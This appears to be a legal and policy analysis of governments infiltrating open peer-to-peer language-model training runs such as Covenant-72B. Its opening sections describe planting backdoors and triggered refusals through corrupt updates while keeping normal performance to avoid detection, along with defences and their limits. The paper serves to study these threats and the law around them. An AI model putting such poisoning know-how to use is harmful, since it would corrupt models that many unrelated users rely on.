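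Under the proposed defence, everyone who receives a participant's work tests it independently, and they share the results before deciding whether to accept it. Among the attacker's direct neighbours, the attack's average success rate fell from between 48% and 63% to at most 2.2%. The defence caught the attacker in every round and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest contributions. However, it needs an honest majority among each participant's neighbours, which Sybil identities could take away. It also looks specifically for planted refusals, so other planted behaviours might get through.

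All four studies adapted existing models, with no reported size above about 8 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence about a run like Covenant-72B, where a behaviour planted early would have to survive months of further training. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But those documents were part of the training data for the whole model. An infiltrator in Covenant-72B would have controlled only its own share of the averaged updates, and the organisers chose the training text.

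### Why a backdoor does not deny anyone the model

A good backdoor leaves the rest of the model working normally. The attackers in these studies preserved ordinary performance because a drop would have exposed them. The members of the run therefore still get a capable model, which the infiltrator has helped to train. A government that wanted to prevent them from having one would have failed, even if its operation had gone as planned.

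A planted refusal comes closer to denial. Biswas and colleagues describe it as a denial of service on a topic the attacker chooses, because the model becomes useless for that topic but works normally for everything else. The trigger has to appear in the requests the government wants to block. A rare word will hardly ever cause a refusal, but if the word is common in that field, users will soon notice the refusals and can retrain the model or rephrase their questions.

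A government could also announce that it had planted a behaviour, hoping that people would stop trusting the model. This might work on cautious users such as banks, but it would reveal the operation and give the organisers a reason to look for a clean checkpoint. A false announcement might scare off the same users without the expense of joining the run.

A backdoor makes more sense for a government that wants to influence or spy on the model's users than for one whose aim is denial. Many of those users may have had nothing to do with the training run.

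### How the organisers would respond

The organisers' easiest response is to ban suspicious peers, even without proof. Data-centre operators already treat unreliable machines similarly. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large training jobs, and operators often set machines aside only because they seemed slow. An open run with spare peers can be just as strict, although it will lose some honest members.

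Identity checks would be the next step, but they work poorly against an opponent that can issue passports. The organisers could also move the project. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B under an open licence, and nearly all of its training text came from a public collection, so another group with enough chips could have continued from a published copy. That group would also have copied any damage that nobody had noticed, so moving the project helps much more against a stoppage than against a backdoor.

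The most drastic response is to stop admitting strangers. This is workable, since INTELLECT-1 and Consilience used whitelists from the start. The infiltrator would lose most of its advantage in numbers, because it could no longer replace banned identities with new ones. But it might keep the places it already had. If the organisers chose approved members by their past work, Sybil identities that had trained well for weeks would be strong candidates.

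Whether whitelisting would defeat the government depends on how much the run needs strangers. At the median rental price, the roughly 160 chips that Covenant-72B used at a time would cost about $1.8 million for 69 days. Determined organisers could raise that sum or find twenty partners they trusted. If they could not replace everyone, the run would slow down rather than end. When participation in Covenant-72B fell below expectations, the team extended the training schedule by 13,500 steps, or about a week at the reported pace.

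The same calculation gives about $37 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and $370 million for one of 10²⁶. At that size, losing its unvetted contributors could end the project. A project that has to approve each member would also find it hard to grow to the size in Epoch AI's highest estimates. Forcing an open network to admit only approved members would then be a partial success for a policy of denial.

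Like identity checks, whitelisting puts someone in charge of entry, and a government may be able to pressure them through the courts, diplomacy or sanctions. This would matter most for a network that previously had no one in charge. It would have made little difference to Covenant-72B, which already had named organisers and a central storage provider.

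## Whether a government may do this under its own law

The law treats joining a run under a false name, watching what happens inside it and sending corrupt updates as quite different acts. In the United States, an agency could probably justify joining and watching, but sending corrupt updates would normally be a crime, so the agency would need specific authority to do it.

### Joining and watching

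The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), prohibits, among other things, obtaining information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. The Supreme Court interpreted those words in 2021, in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a number plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. As the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, the Court held that a person who may obtain certain information does not break the Act by obtaining it for a forbidden reason. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), a law firm's commentary, describes the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either may or may not enter a system or part of one.

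An open training run leaves the gate up for everyone, so an agency that registers and does the work probably has authorised access, whatever its motives. Registering under a false name complicates this only a little. Another law firm's commentary, Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, points out that the Court did not explain how a wrongdoer must get past a gate, so a written rule against multiple identities might or might not count as one. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that researchers could open fake accounts on job sites to test for discrimination without breaking the Act, even though the sites' terms forbade it.

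Two kinds of entry look riskier. The first is disguising altered software to pass the check that the Pluralis runs perform on each arriving machine, which is much more like bypassing a technical barrier than ignoring a rule. The second is returning after a ban. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures had acted without authorisation when it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses.

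Watching a run raises a Fourth Amendment question, because the amendment restricts searches of anything people can reasonably expect to keep private. Members of an open run send their updates to strangers, and several federal appeals courts have found that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in files they share openly on peer-to-peer networks. In 2016 the judge in the Farrell case found the same for Tor users' internet addresses, reasoning that users have to reveal them to relays run by strangers.

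Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs American intelligence agencies, sets the stricter limit on them. Section 2.9 lets their staff secretly join organisations in the United States only under approved procedures. They may not do so to influence what the organisation or its members do, except when they participate on behalf of the FBI in a lawful investigation, or when the group is made up mainly of foreigners and the agency reasonably believes it is acting for a foreign power.

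This rule fits infiltration closely, since poisoning a run is meant to influence what its members produce. It is less clear whether a shifting set of registered machines counts as an "organization in the United States". A president could also rewrite the order, and members of a run could not sue to enforce it.

### Whether a corrupt update is damage

A different part of the Act covers sabotage. It applies to anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The Act defines "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or software. A corrupt update fits this wording well, because it is information that an attacker sends to change the parameters stored on other people's machines.

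The agency's permission to take part would be a weak defence, because the Act requires permission for the damage itself. Michael Thomas, who managed computer systems for a Texas software company, deleted backups and disabled alerts before he resigned in 2011. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because nobody had given him permission to delete files to harm the company.

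An infiltrator's lawyers could argue that the other peers chose to apply the update after their own validator had accepted it. That argument is weak if the peers accepted it only because the sender deceived them. A better argument is that nobody can show any damage, since averaging may dilute one bad update so much that its effect on the finished model is too small to measure. However, attempting any offence under section 1030 is also a crime, as the Congressional Research Service notes in a general guide to the section. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, because honest members of a Gauntlet run also send bad updates by accident.

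Intentional damage becomes a felony, with a maximum sentence of ten years, if the victims lose at least $5,000 in a year. The cost of restoring data counts as a loss. At a rental price of about $50 an hour per peer, twenty Covenant-72B peers used about $1,000 of computing an hour, so an attack that forced them to repeat five hours of training would reach the threshold.

An infiltrator that withdrew all its peers at once would probably not commit the offence, because it would interrupt the run without sending anything harmful, and a volunteer has no duty to stay.

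### The exception for government agencies

Section 1030(f) of the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by American law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. The exemption removes the Act's own prohibition but grants no new power, so an agency still needs lawful authority from another source, usually a judge or the president.

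The exception covers federal, state and local police as well as federal intelligence agencies. It does not mention the armed forces, which rely on a separate law, and it does not protect foreign governments. If a British agency poisoned a training run and damaged copies of the model on American machines, its staff could in principle face prosecution in the United States.

### What a warrant can authorise

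Federal judges issue search warrants under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Until December 2016 they could, with few exceptions, approve searches only within their own districts, which made it hard to get a warrant for computers that were spread across the country or whose location was unknown. The amended rule lets a judge approve a remote search outside the district if someone has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if investigators are looking into criminal damage to computers and the damaged machines are in at least five districts.

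The FBI used the five-district provision against PlugX, a spying program that Chinese state-backed hackers had put on thousands of Windows computers. French police had gained access to the server that controlled one version of it. Since September 2023, at least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted that server. The program had a built-in command to delete itself, and an FBI agent explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* how the FBI would use it:

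1. An infected computer contacts the server and waits for orders.
2. The server asks for its internet address, so that the FBI can act only on machines in the United States.
3. The server sends the command, and the program removes its files and its automatic start-up settings and then shuts down.

The FBI had tested the deletion command and found that it did not affect the owner's own files or programs. The warrant treated deletion as a way of "seizing" the malware, an instrument of the hackers' crime, and forbade copying or seizing any other content. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI obtained nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025.

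A warrant to remove malware from victims' computers is a poor precedent for poisoning a volunteer training run. The machines in a training run have no malware, so the five-district provision does not apply. The provision on hidden locations might apply to peers that disguise their addresses, but the judge would still need evidence of a crime. Both provisions also cover only searching computers and seizing or copying information. Adding false content is even harder to count as seizure than deletion, which already stretches the term.

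The best precedent for the government is the Kelihos warrant of 2017, which let the FBI send false peer lists to infected computers. But those lists went to a criminal's program and helped the computer's owner, whereas a volunteer in a training run wants the program to work. Judges have also tended to approve limited changes. The warrant attached to *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (Newman, 2021), an FBI agent's request to act against the Emotet botnet, ruled out altering how the computers worked beyond a few listed steps.

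Two practical features of a warrant create further problems for an infiltrator. A PlugX command affected one machine at a time, so the FBI could leave foreign computers alone, but a corrupt update enters the average and reaches every peer, including those abroad. Investigators must also make reasonable efforts to notify the people they have searched. A judge can delay the notice, normally for up to 30 days and longer if the facts justify it. A government that wanted only to disrupt a run might accept having to give notice, but a planted behaviour is useless once the organisers have been told about it.

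### What the run would have to do wrong

The main obstacle to a warrant is the lack of a crime. No law in force in the EU or California bans training a model merely because it is large or because strangers are training it.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act bans certain uses of AI, but training a model above that threshold is legal. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict or withdraw a model. It takes these measures openly, against a named company.

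California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 200 times the amount used to train Covenant-72B. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have additional duties. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Some runs might break other laws, for example if organisers pay tokens to someone under American sanctions or members train on illegal images. Police could then investigate the people responsible. A sanctions offence justifies tracing the payments, but hardly corrupting a model that mostly innocent people helped to train.

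Congress has considered bills that would regulate AI more strictly, but some suit this problem better than others. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced models. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres (U.S. Senate, 2026). A halt would not stop volunteers from training on machines they already have, and might make peer-to-peer training more attractive.

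#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would change the position much more, but it has not become law. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that someone could easily modify to reach the human level also counts. The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

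The bill also covers less capable systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would make today's leading models illegal, judging by the sponsors' own description of current AI. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

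The word "possess" would matter a great deal for an open run, because every peer in a data-parallel run holds the whole model. If the model developed a banned trait, every peer might be breaking the law, at least if it knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. A member of a Pluralis run never holds the whole model, though it might still be "developing" one. A model like Covenant-72B was probably too weak to raise the question seriously, but a network that adapted a strong published model could start with one that already had a banned trait.

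The bill would also require developers to submit plans before starting and get approval before releasing a model. A network with nobody in charge would have trouble doing either. Police would then have a crime to investigate, and copies of the model could become illegal property for them to seize.

Even so, the case for poisoning would remain weak. The sponsors' summary would have the new AI agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of banned systems, but it lists no power to corrupt a model secretly. A judge who could order an illegal model deleted would have little reason to approve a damaged version that people might keep using. In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill aimed at AI that designs better AI. That bill would not affect most open training runs.

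### Covert action and military operations

An intelligence operation does not require a suspected crime. Under section 3093 of title 50 of the US Code, the president can order *covert action*, which is an operation to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government intends to hide its role. Poisoning a foreign-run training project to deny another country a capable model could well qualify.

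The president must first sign a written "finding" that the operation supports an identifiable foreign-policy objective and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written version can follow within 48 hours. The president must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation starts, but can limit the report to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The committees can object, question officials and refuse future funding, but they have no formal veto, and no judge reviews the finding.

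A presidential finding cannot authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a federal statute. Poisoning might otherwise break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity, so a valid finding probably takes the operation outside it. This reasoning is a little circular, because the operation must already be lawful to qualify for the exception that makes it lawful.

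The word "abroad" is a more serious constraint. The statute clearly covers a project run by a foreign government's laboratory, but it fits much less well if an American company organises the run and half the peers are in Ohio. The restriction on secretly joining American organisations would also apply in that case. An open run may have peers both in the United States and abroad, and its organisers may not know where many of them live.

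The armed forces have separate authority under section 394 of title 10, passed in 2018, which confirms that the Defense Department may carry out secret cyber operations short of war when properly authorised. The section also classes these operations as traditional military activities, which do not require a finding under the covert-action law. The reported Cyber Command operation against Trickbot seems to fit this pattern.

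Many of the purposes listed in section 394 are defensive, such as deterring attacks or responding to malicious cyber activity, and training a language model is not an attack. But the law also covers secret operations that the president or the defence secretary directs as part of a military plan, which gives the executive wide discretion. The defence secretary must notify the armed-services committees in writing within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation, so Congress may learn of one only after the corrupt updates have reached every participant.

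### What the volunteers could claim

Members of a poisoned run might object that the government had interfered with their speech. An American appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The law on AI models is unsettled. In 2025, early in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A list of 72 billion parameters conveys even less to a human reader. The members have a better argument that they are a lawful association working on a shared project, whether or not the parameters count as speech.

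For years the FBI secretly worked against the Socialist Workers Party, a small American political party, using informers, burgling its offices and trying to set its members against one another. In 1986 a federal judge in New York awarded the party $264,000, including $42,500 for the disruption. A political party has a stronger claim to protection than a group training a model for tokens, but the case shows that the government can be liable for disrupting a lawful group even when nobody goes to prison.

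The volunteers could also seek compensation for the computing wasted because of the sabotage. Spoiling a week of Covenant-72B's training would have cost its peers about $168,000 in total, at $50 an hour each. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but courts often reject claims for damage police cause while enforcing the law. In 2019 an appeals court refused compensation to a Colorado man whose house police had wrecked to catch an armed shoplifter hiding inside.

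The members could sue instead under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows damages claims against the government for wrongs by its employees. The Act excludes claims over many policy decisions and claims that arise in foreign countries, and claimants must usually file within two years. The Supreme Court has also made it much harder to sue individual federal officials for violating constitutional rights. Secrecy is another obstacle, because members who think their model turned out badly by chance will not sue, and the government can ask a court to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. These claims would probably deter an openly announced operation more than a secret one.

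### British and European law

British law distinguishes interfering with a computer to get information from interfering with it to cause harm. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an *equipment interference* warrant allows an agency to hack devices to obtain communications or other information. For the intelligence agencies, a minister must approve the warrant and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge, must then confirm the decision. Such a warrant could cover watching a training run from a hacked machine, but it does not cover poisoning, because its purpose must be to obtain information.

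The intelligence agencies have an older and broader power under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. A minister can authorise interference with property, and can protect officers from British legal liability for acts abroad, if the minister considers the operation necessary for the agency's work and proportionate. A judicial commissioner does not have to approve these authorisations in advance, so the agencies can spoil a training run's model without a judge's approval, even though they may need it to read the run's data.

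Without such authority, poisoning would very probably be a crime in Britain. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 prohibits unauthorised acts meant to impair a program's operation or the reliability of data, and allows up to ten years in prison. "Reliability" describes what a corrupt update damages even better than the American term "integrity". As in the United States, a government that needed the model itself to be illegal would have to wait for a new law. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligence.

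The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize illegal access and illegal data interference. The access offence applies only if the intruder gets past a security measure, so joining an open run would not usually be enough on its own. Data interference includes intentionally damaging or altering computer data "without right", at least in cases that are not minor, so a corrupt update that does noticeable harm should qualify.

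The directive has no general exemption for governments, but an act is "without right" only if neither the owner nor national law permits it. Each country can therefore give its police special powers. Since 2019, Dutch police with a judge's approval have been able to hack into computers and make data inaccessible. That power is closer to disruption than anything in Rule 41, but police can use it only when investigating serious crimes. National security remains each member state's responsibility, so intelligence agencies follow national law.

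### Private contractors

A government could try to hire a firm to do the work, as the record labels hired MediaDefender. Congress considered giving such firms legal protection in 2002, when Representative Howard Berman of California introduced the Peer to Peer Piracy Prevention Act. The bill would have protected copyright owners from lawsuits and prosecution if they blocked, diverted or otherwise impaired illegal sharing of their own works on peer-to-peer networks.

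Berman's bill would have let copyright owners return false search results and block connections, but not alter or delete files on another person's computer without permission. They would have had to tell the attorney general about their methods in advance, and they would have lost the bill's protection if they caused financial loss to bystanders, so Revision3 could still have sued. The bill never came to a vote. Even if it had passed and covered AI training, its ban on altering other people's files would have ruled out poisoning a model.

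Later proposals dealt with "hacking back", in which a victim of a cyberattack takes action on the attacker's computers. Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes a failed bill, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act of 2019, which would have let any American company that suffered an attack disrupt the attacker's activity against its network.

In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving *letters of marque*, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack their enemies. Congress.wiki's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025* explains that the president would license private parties who had posted a security bond to seize the people or property of foreign cybercrime groups. Schweikert said the United States had not issued such letters since the War of 1812. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies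 to Mull Legal Limits* reported in March 2026 that Congress had not acted on the bill. It also warned that hacking back could harm innocent people and disrupt existing investigations.

Support for authorising private hacking grew during 2026. In March the Trump administration published a cyber strategy that proposed a larger role for companies in offensive operations. In July a Senate committee approved a pilot programme for private hacking, according to *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026). The same month, Senator Mike Lee and Representative Tim Burchett introduced a new letters-of-marque bill. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026) promised "digital privateers" who would raid cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries.

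Without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August that lets vetted companies attack suspected foreign cybercriminals under federal supervision, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Larson (2026), in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*, said it gave few details. The security blogger Robert Graham, quoted in The National (2026), read it mainly as an instruction to law-enforcement agencies to list what they might let companies do.

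A memorandum cannot repeal the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a contractor's safest argument is that it is carrying out an agency's own lawfully authorised work. A firm that poisoned a run on its own initiative could not argue this. The memorandum is also about criminals, and no law now in force makes volunteers criminals for training a model together. Lee's reference to "foreign adversaries" is broader and might cover a run controlled by a hostile government, but it would be much harder to apply to an open run with American members.

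## What international law says about networks that cross borders

A government's licence protects a hacker only in that government's own courts, and an open training run can have peers under many legal systems. Suppose a British agency, with a minister's approval, sends corrupt updates to a run whose peers are private volunteers in Austria, Azerbaijan, France (Britain's ally in NATO), Nigeria, Thailand and Vietnam. Training the model is legal in all six countries.

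The minister's approval is no defence against the six governments, because a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking an international obligation. Those obligations come from treaties and from *customary law*, which is what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. No general treaty sets out what states may do to one another's computers in peacetime, so most of the dispute is about custom. In 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, said more than 100 states had published their views, alone or jointly.

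### Sovereignty

Sovereignty gives a state authority over its territory, including the computers on it. Governments broadly agree that sovereignty applies online. They disagree about whether a cyber operation can be unlawful merely because it violates another state's sovereignty, when it is neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention in that state's affairs.

The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) accepts sovereignty as a general principle but not as the source of a separate ban on cyber operations. Paul Ney, then the US Defense Department's chief lawyer, took a similar view in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). He argued that states' practice was too inconsistent to support a general ban on entering foreign networks without consent, and that many states had stayed silent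 about publicly known intrusions.

Most governments that have taken a position disagree with Britain and treat sovereignty as a binding rule. Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, prohibits operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The manual's experts were unanimous that sovereignty is a binding rule, according to the CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia that sponsored it. Most of the 27 NATO members that had stated a view by early 2026 also treated sovereignty as a rule, according to a survey summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*.

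The manual is influential but is not law, and its critics think it went too far. In *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*, a Hoover Institution paper, Jack Goldsmith and Alex Loomis doubt that the detailed tests under Rule 4 have any basis in customary international law. The essay *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* suggests another reason for some states' reluctance, which is that they value their own freedom to operate abroad more than protection from others.

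If sovereignty is a rule, Britain's liability depends on how much harm is needed to break it. The Tallinn experts agreed that causing physical damage or making a computer stop working is enough. They could not agree about an operation that alters data while the machine keeps running. A corrupt update is this kind of operation, since it would make the model worse while the volunteers' chips kept working normally. The NATO members in the survey would mostly excuse negligible effects, condemn substantial ones and judge the rest case by case.

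Two published positions are much stricter:

- France's defence ministry stated in 2019 that any effect a foreign state produces on French territory by digital means is a breach of sovereignty. The text appears in the CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. France would consider how serious the breach was only when deciding how to respond.
- The African Union considers any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another state unlawful, however little harm it does. It explained in the CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* that a minimum level of harm would favour the states with the best hackers.

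Under France's test, Britain would have broken the law as soon as a corrupt update wasted computing time in France, so France, though an ally, has the clearest legal complaint. Nigeria's case under the African Union's test is a little weaker because anyone can join the run and the peers download the updates themselves, although permission to contribute training is hardly permission to sabotage it.

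Austria and France also subscribe to the Council of the European Union's *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024), under which an operation may violate sovereignty if it infringes a state's territorial integrity or interferes with government functions. The declaration's wording does not settle whether poisoning a model trained by volunteers would be a violation. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, Thailand said in July 2025 that sovereignty applies in full online and that an operation can be wrongful without amounting to force.

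Joining the run only to watch it is easier to defend. Ney held that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, since no treaty bans it and states practise it widely. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, finds this argument unconvincing and thinks the African Union's statement has made it very difficult to sustain. The African Union represents 55 states, so its view affects what counts as customary law, but so does governments' continued spying on one another. An agency that registers for an open run and only reads the updates can also argue that the organisers let it in.

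### Whether spoiling private work coerces a state

Britain does accept the rule against intervention. The International Court of Justice explained in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that a state breaks this rule when it coerces another state over something every state may decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The British statement lists manipulating an election, undermining a financial system and attacking essential medical services as examples.

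The volunteers' model is not obviously the result of any government's decision. Sabotage would frustrate the volunteers, but it would not force the Thai government to do anything or give anything up. Chatham House (2019), the London policy institute, described coercion as depriving a state of its free will in exercising its sovereign functions, to compel an outcome. By that definition, the British operation almost certainly falls outside the rule.

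The African Union defines coercion more broadly, to include any policy designed to restrain a foreign state's will, even if the state keeps some choice and the attempt fails. France goes further, stating that digital interference which may harm its political, economic, social or cultural system may be a prohibited intervention. Ney advised military lawyers to "tread carefully" wherever even a few states had publicly taken a stricter view.

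The case against Britain would be stronger if Vietnam had adopted the run as its national AI programme to avoid depending on foreign companies, because the sabotage would then be aimed at an economic policy. It would also be stronger if Britain told the six governments that it would keep spoiling runs until they banned open training, because that would be coercion in the ordinary sense of the word. Publicising the sabotage to deter future runs could therefore be intervention if Britain directed the warning at the volunteers' governments, but probably not if it directed the warning at the volunteers themselves.

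### Why a worse model is not a use of force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Governments judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by its effects, which most compare with the effects of conventional weapons. The British statement refers to physical destruction, injury and death. Spoiling a training run wastes electricity, rental fees and perhaps several months of work, but it doesn't injure anyone or break anything.

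Some governments accept that an operation without physical effects might be a use of force. The EU's declaration mentions severe interruptions of daily life and the combined effects of several operations. France would consider whether the attacker was military, how deep the intrusion went, what effects it had or was meant to have, and what kind of system it targeted. Even if a British military unit sent the updates, poisoning a language model trained by volunteers would be a very weak case on the other three factors.

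A backdoor could change this if people later used the model to run equipment whose failure could cause physical harm. If the agency planted a behaviour that it expected to make a power station or a hospital's equipment fail, the physical harm would count, even though the attack began with an update. Few people would let a model like Covenant-72B run a power station, but they might let a much stronger one.

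Britain could not claim self-defence either. That right requires an armed attack, or at least an imminent one, and training a model is not an attack. France explicitly rejects preventive force against a threat that is not yet imminent.

### Countermeasures and the duty to stop harmful activity

A *countermeasure* is a normally unlawful act that a state takes in response to another state's unlawful act, to make that state comply with the law. If Nigeria had broken an obligation to Britain, Britain might be allowed to breach Nigeria's sovereignty in return. Under the EU's declaration, countermeasures must be proportionate and reversible, and must end when the original violation ends. Britain does not think a state must always give notice first, because a warning could expose a secret capability.

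Nigeria has not done anything to Britain, though. A state is normally responsible only for its own organs and for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Private volunteers who train a lawful model on their own initiative fall into neither group. Under the same rules, Britain would still be responsible if it paid a contractor to send the updates.

Britain might argue instead that the six governments were at fault for letting the run continue. This argument relies on *due diligence*, a state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice stated the duty in 1949, in the Corfu Channel case. Two British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, killing more than forty sailors. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and held it responsible for giving no warning.

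The Court also found against Britain. After the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to collect evidence. The Court ruled that this violated Albanian sovereignty, even though Albania was at fault and the mines were real. A state that enters a foreign network to deal with a suspected danger is in a similar position.

States disagree on whether due diligence is binding online. The EU's declaration says it obliges a state to take feasible measures once it knows, or ought to know, about a harmful operation, but not to monitor every computer in its territory. The African Union agrees and adds that a state's technical and financial means affect what it must do. France says that a failure to meet the duty can justify countermeasures but never force. Britain and the United States consider the duty good practice but not yet customary law in cyberspace,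 so the British agency would have to rely on a duty that its own government does not consider binding.

The argument would fail even under the French view, because the duty concerns acts that violate other states' rights, and training a model does not violate any state's rights. The argument would be stronger if members used the model to hack British hospitals and Nigeria knowingly let them continue. But Britain's complaint would then be about the hacking, and ruining the next training run would be a poor way to stop it.

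Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has broken international law, but a corrupt update would reach peers in all six countries. Britain would have to prove a violation by each government or find another justification for the harm in the remaining countries. Even a host government that did everything Britain asked could not end the run alone, because it could disconnect only the peers on its own territory.

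Britain could not easily act on behalf of another victim. Delerue, a specialist in the law of cyber operations, found only six states that unequivocally support some form of countermeasures by a state that has not been injured. Austria is one of them, but France rules such measures out. If Britain acted on an unfounded belief that a host had broken the law, Britain could be responsible for an unlawful act, as the CCDCOE notes.

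The reversibility requirement would also make subversion harder to justify than sabotage, because restoring a clean checkpoint does not fix copies of a backdoored model that people have already downloaded.

### Necessity and catastrophic AI risk

*Necessity* looks like a better defence for Britain, because it does not require anyone else to have broken the law. Its usual statement is Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN expert body, completed in 2001. The Commission's commentary gives an example from 1967, when a Liberian oil tanker ran aground outside British waters and began to pollute the English coast. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested.

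A state that pleads necessity has to meet all of these conditions:

- It is protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.
- Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest.
- It does not seriously damage an essential interest of the states affected, or of the international community.
- It did not contribute to the situation.
- The obligation it wants to break does not itself exclude the plea.

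Suppose Britain claims that the run could produce an AI system capable of killing a large part of humanity. Survival is an essential interest, and the peril would be grave if it were real. Spoiling a volunteer project would probably not damage an essential interest of the six states. Britain's first difficulty would be showing that the peril is imminent.

The International Court of Justice considered the meaning of "imminent" in 1997, when Hungary tried to justify abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. Hungary said the dams would harm its environment and drinking water. The Court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but found the harm Hungary feared too uncertain. It also found that Hungary had other ways to respond and had helped bring the situation about.

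Britain's claim would have the same three weaknesses. First, researchers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the largest open run so far took a small fraction of the computing used to train frontier models. Second, Britain could approach the organisers, the host governments or the company that stores the updates, and these alternatives would weaken its claim even if they were slower or more expensive. Third, Google DeepMind, which develops some of the world's strongest models, has its headquarters in London, so the six governments would ask why Britain allowed that work while calling a much weaker model an imminent threat to humanity.

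Poisoning must also succeed in protecting the interest at stake. An operation that delays a model by a few days, or leaves a capable model with a backdoor, would not save anyone from the danger Britain described.

Britain's plea of necessity would be stronger if an open training run were about to finish a model that independent tests had shown to be extremely dangerous, and the hosts had refused to act. Even then, Britain would have to show that sabotage was likely to work. The African Union has reserved its position on the limits of necessity in cyberspace, so Nigeria might not accept the same conditions as France.

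### Operation Glowing Symphony

The United States faced the problem of servers in other countries in 2016, when it attacked Islamic State's propaganda in Operation Glowing Symphony. Cyber Command obtained the group's account passwords, deleted battlefield videos and other material, and locked its propagandists out. Some of the accounts were on commercial servers far from Iraq and Syria. Nakashima (2017), in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, reported for The Washington Post that the Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside the war zones where it might find such material.

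The heads of the CIA and FBI, the secretary of state and the director of national intelligence wanted to tell the countries concerned, especially allies, because they worried that secret action would damage cooperation on intelligence and policing. The defence secretary and his commanders replied that their existing authority did not require them to give notice, that there would be no harmful side effects, and that a warning might leak.

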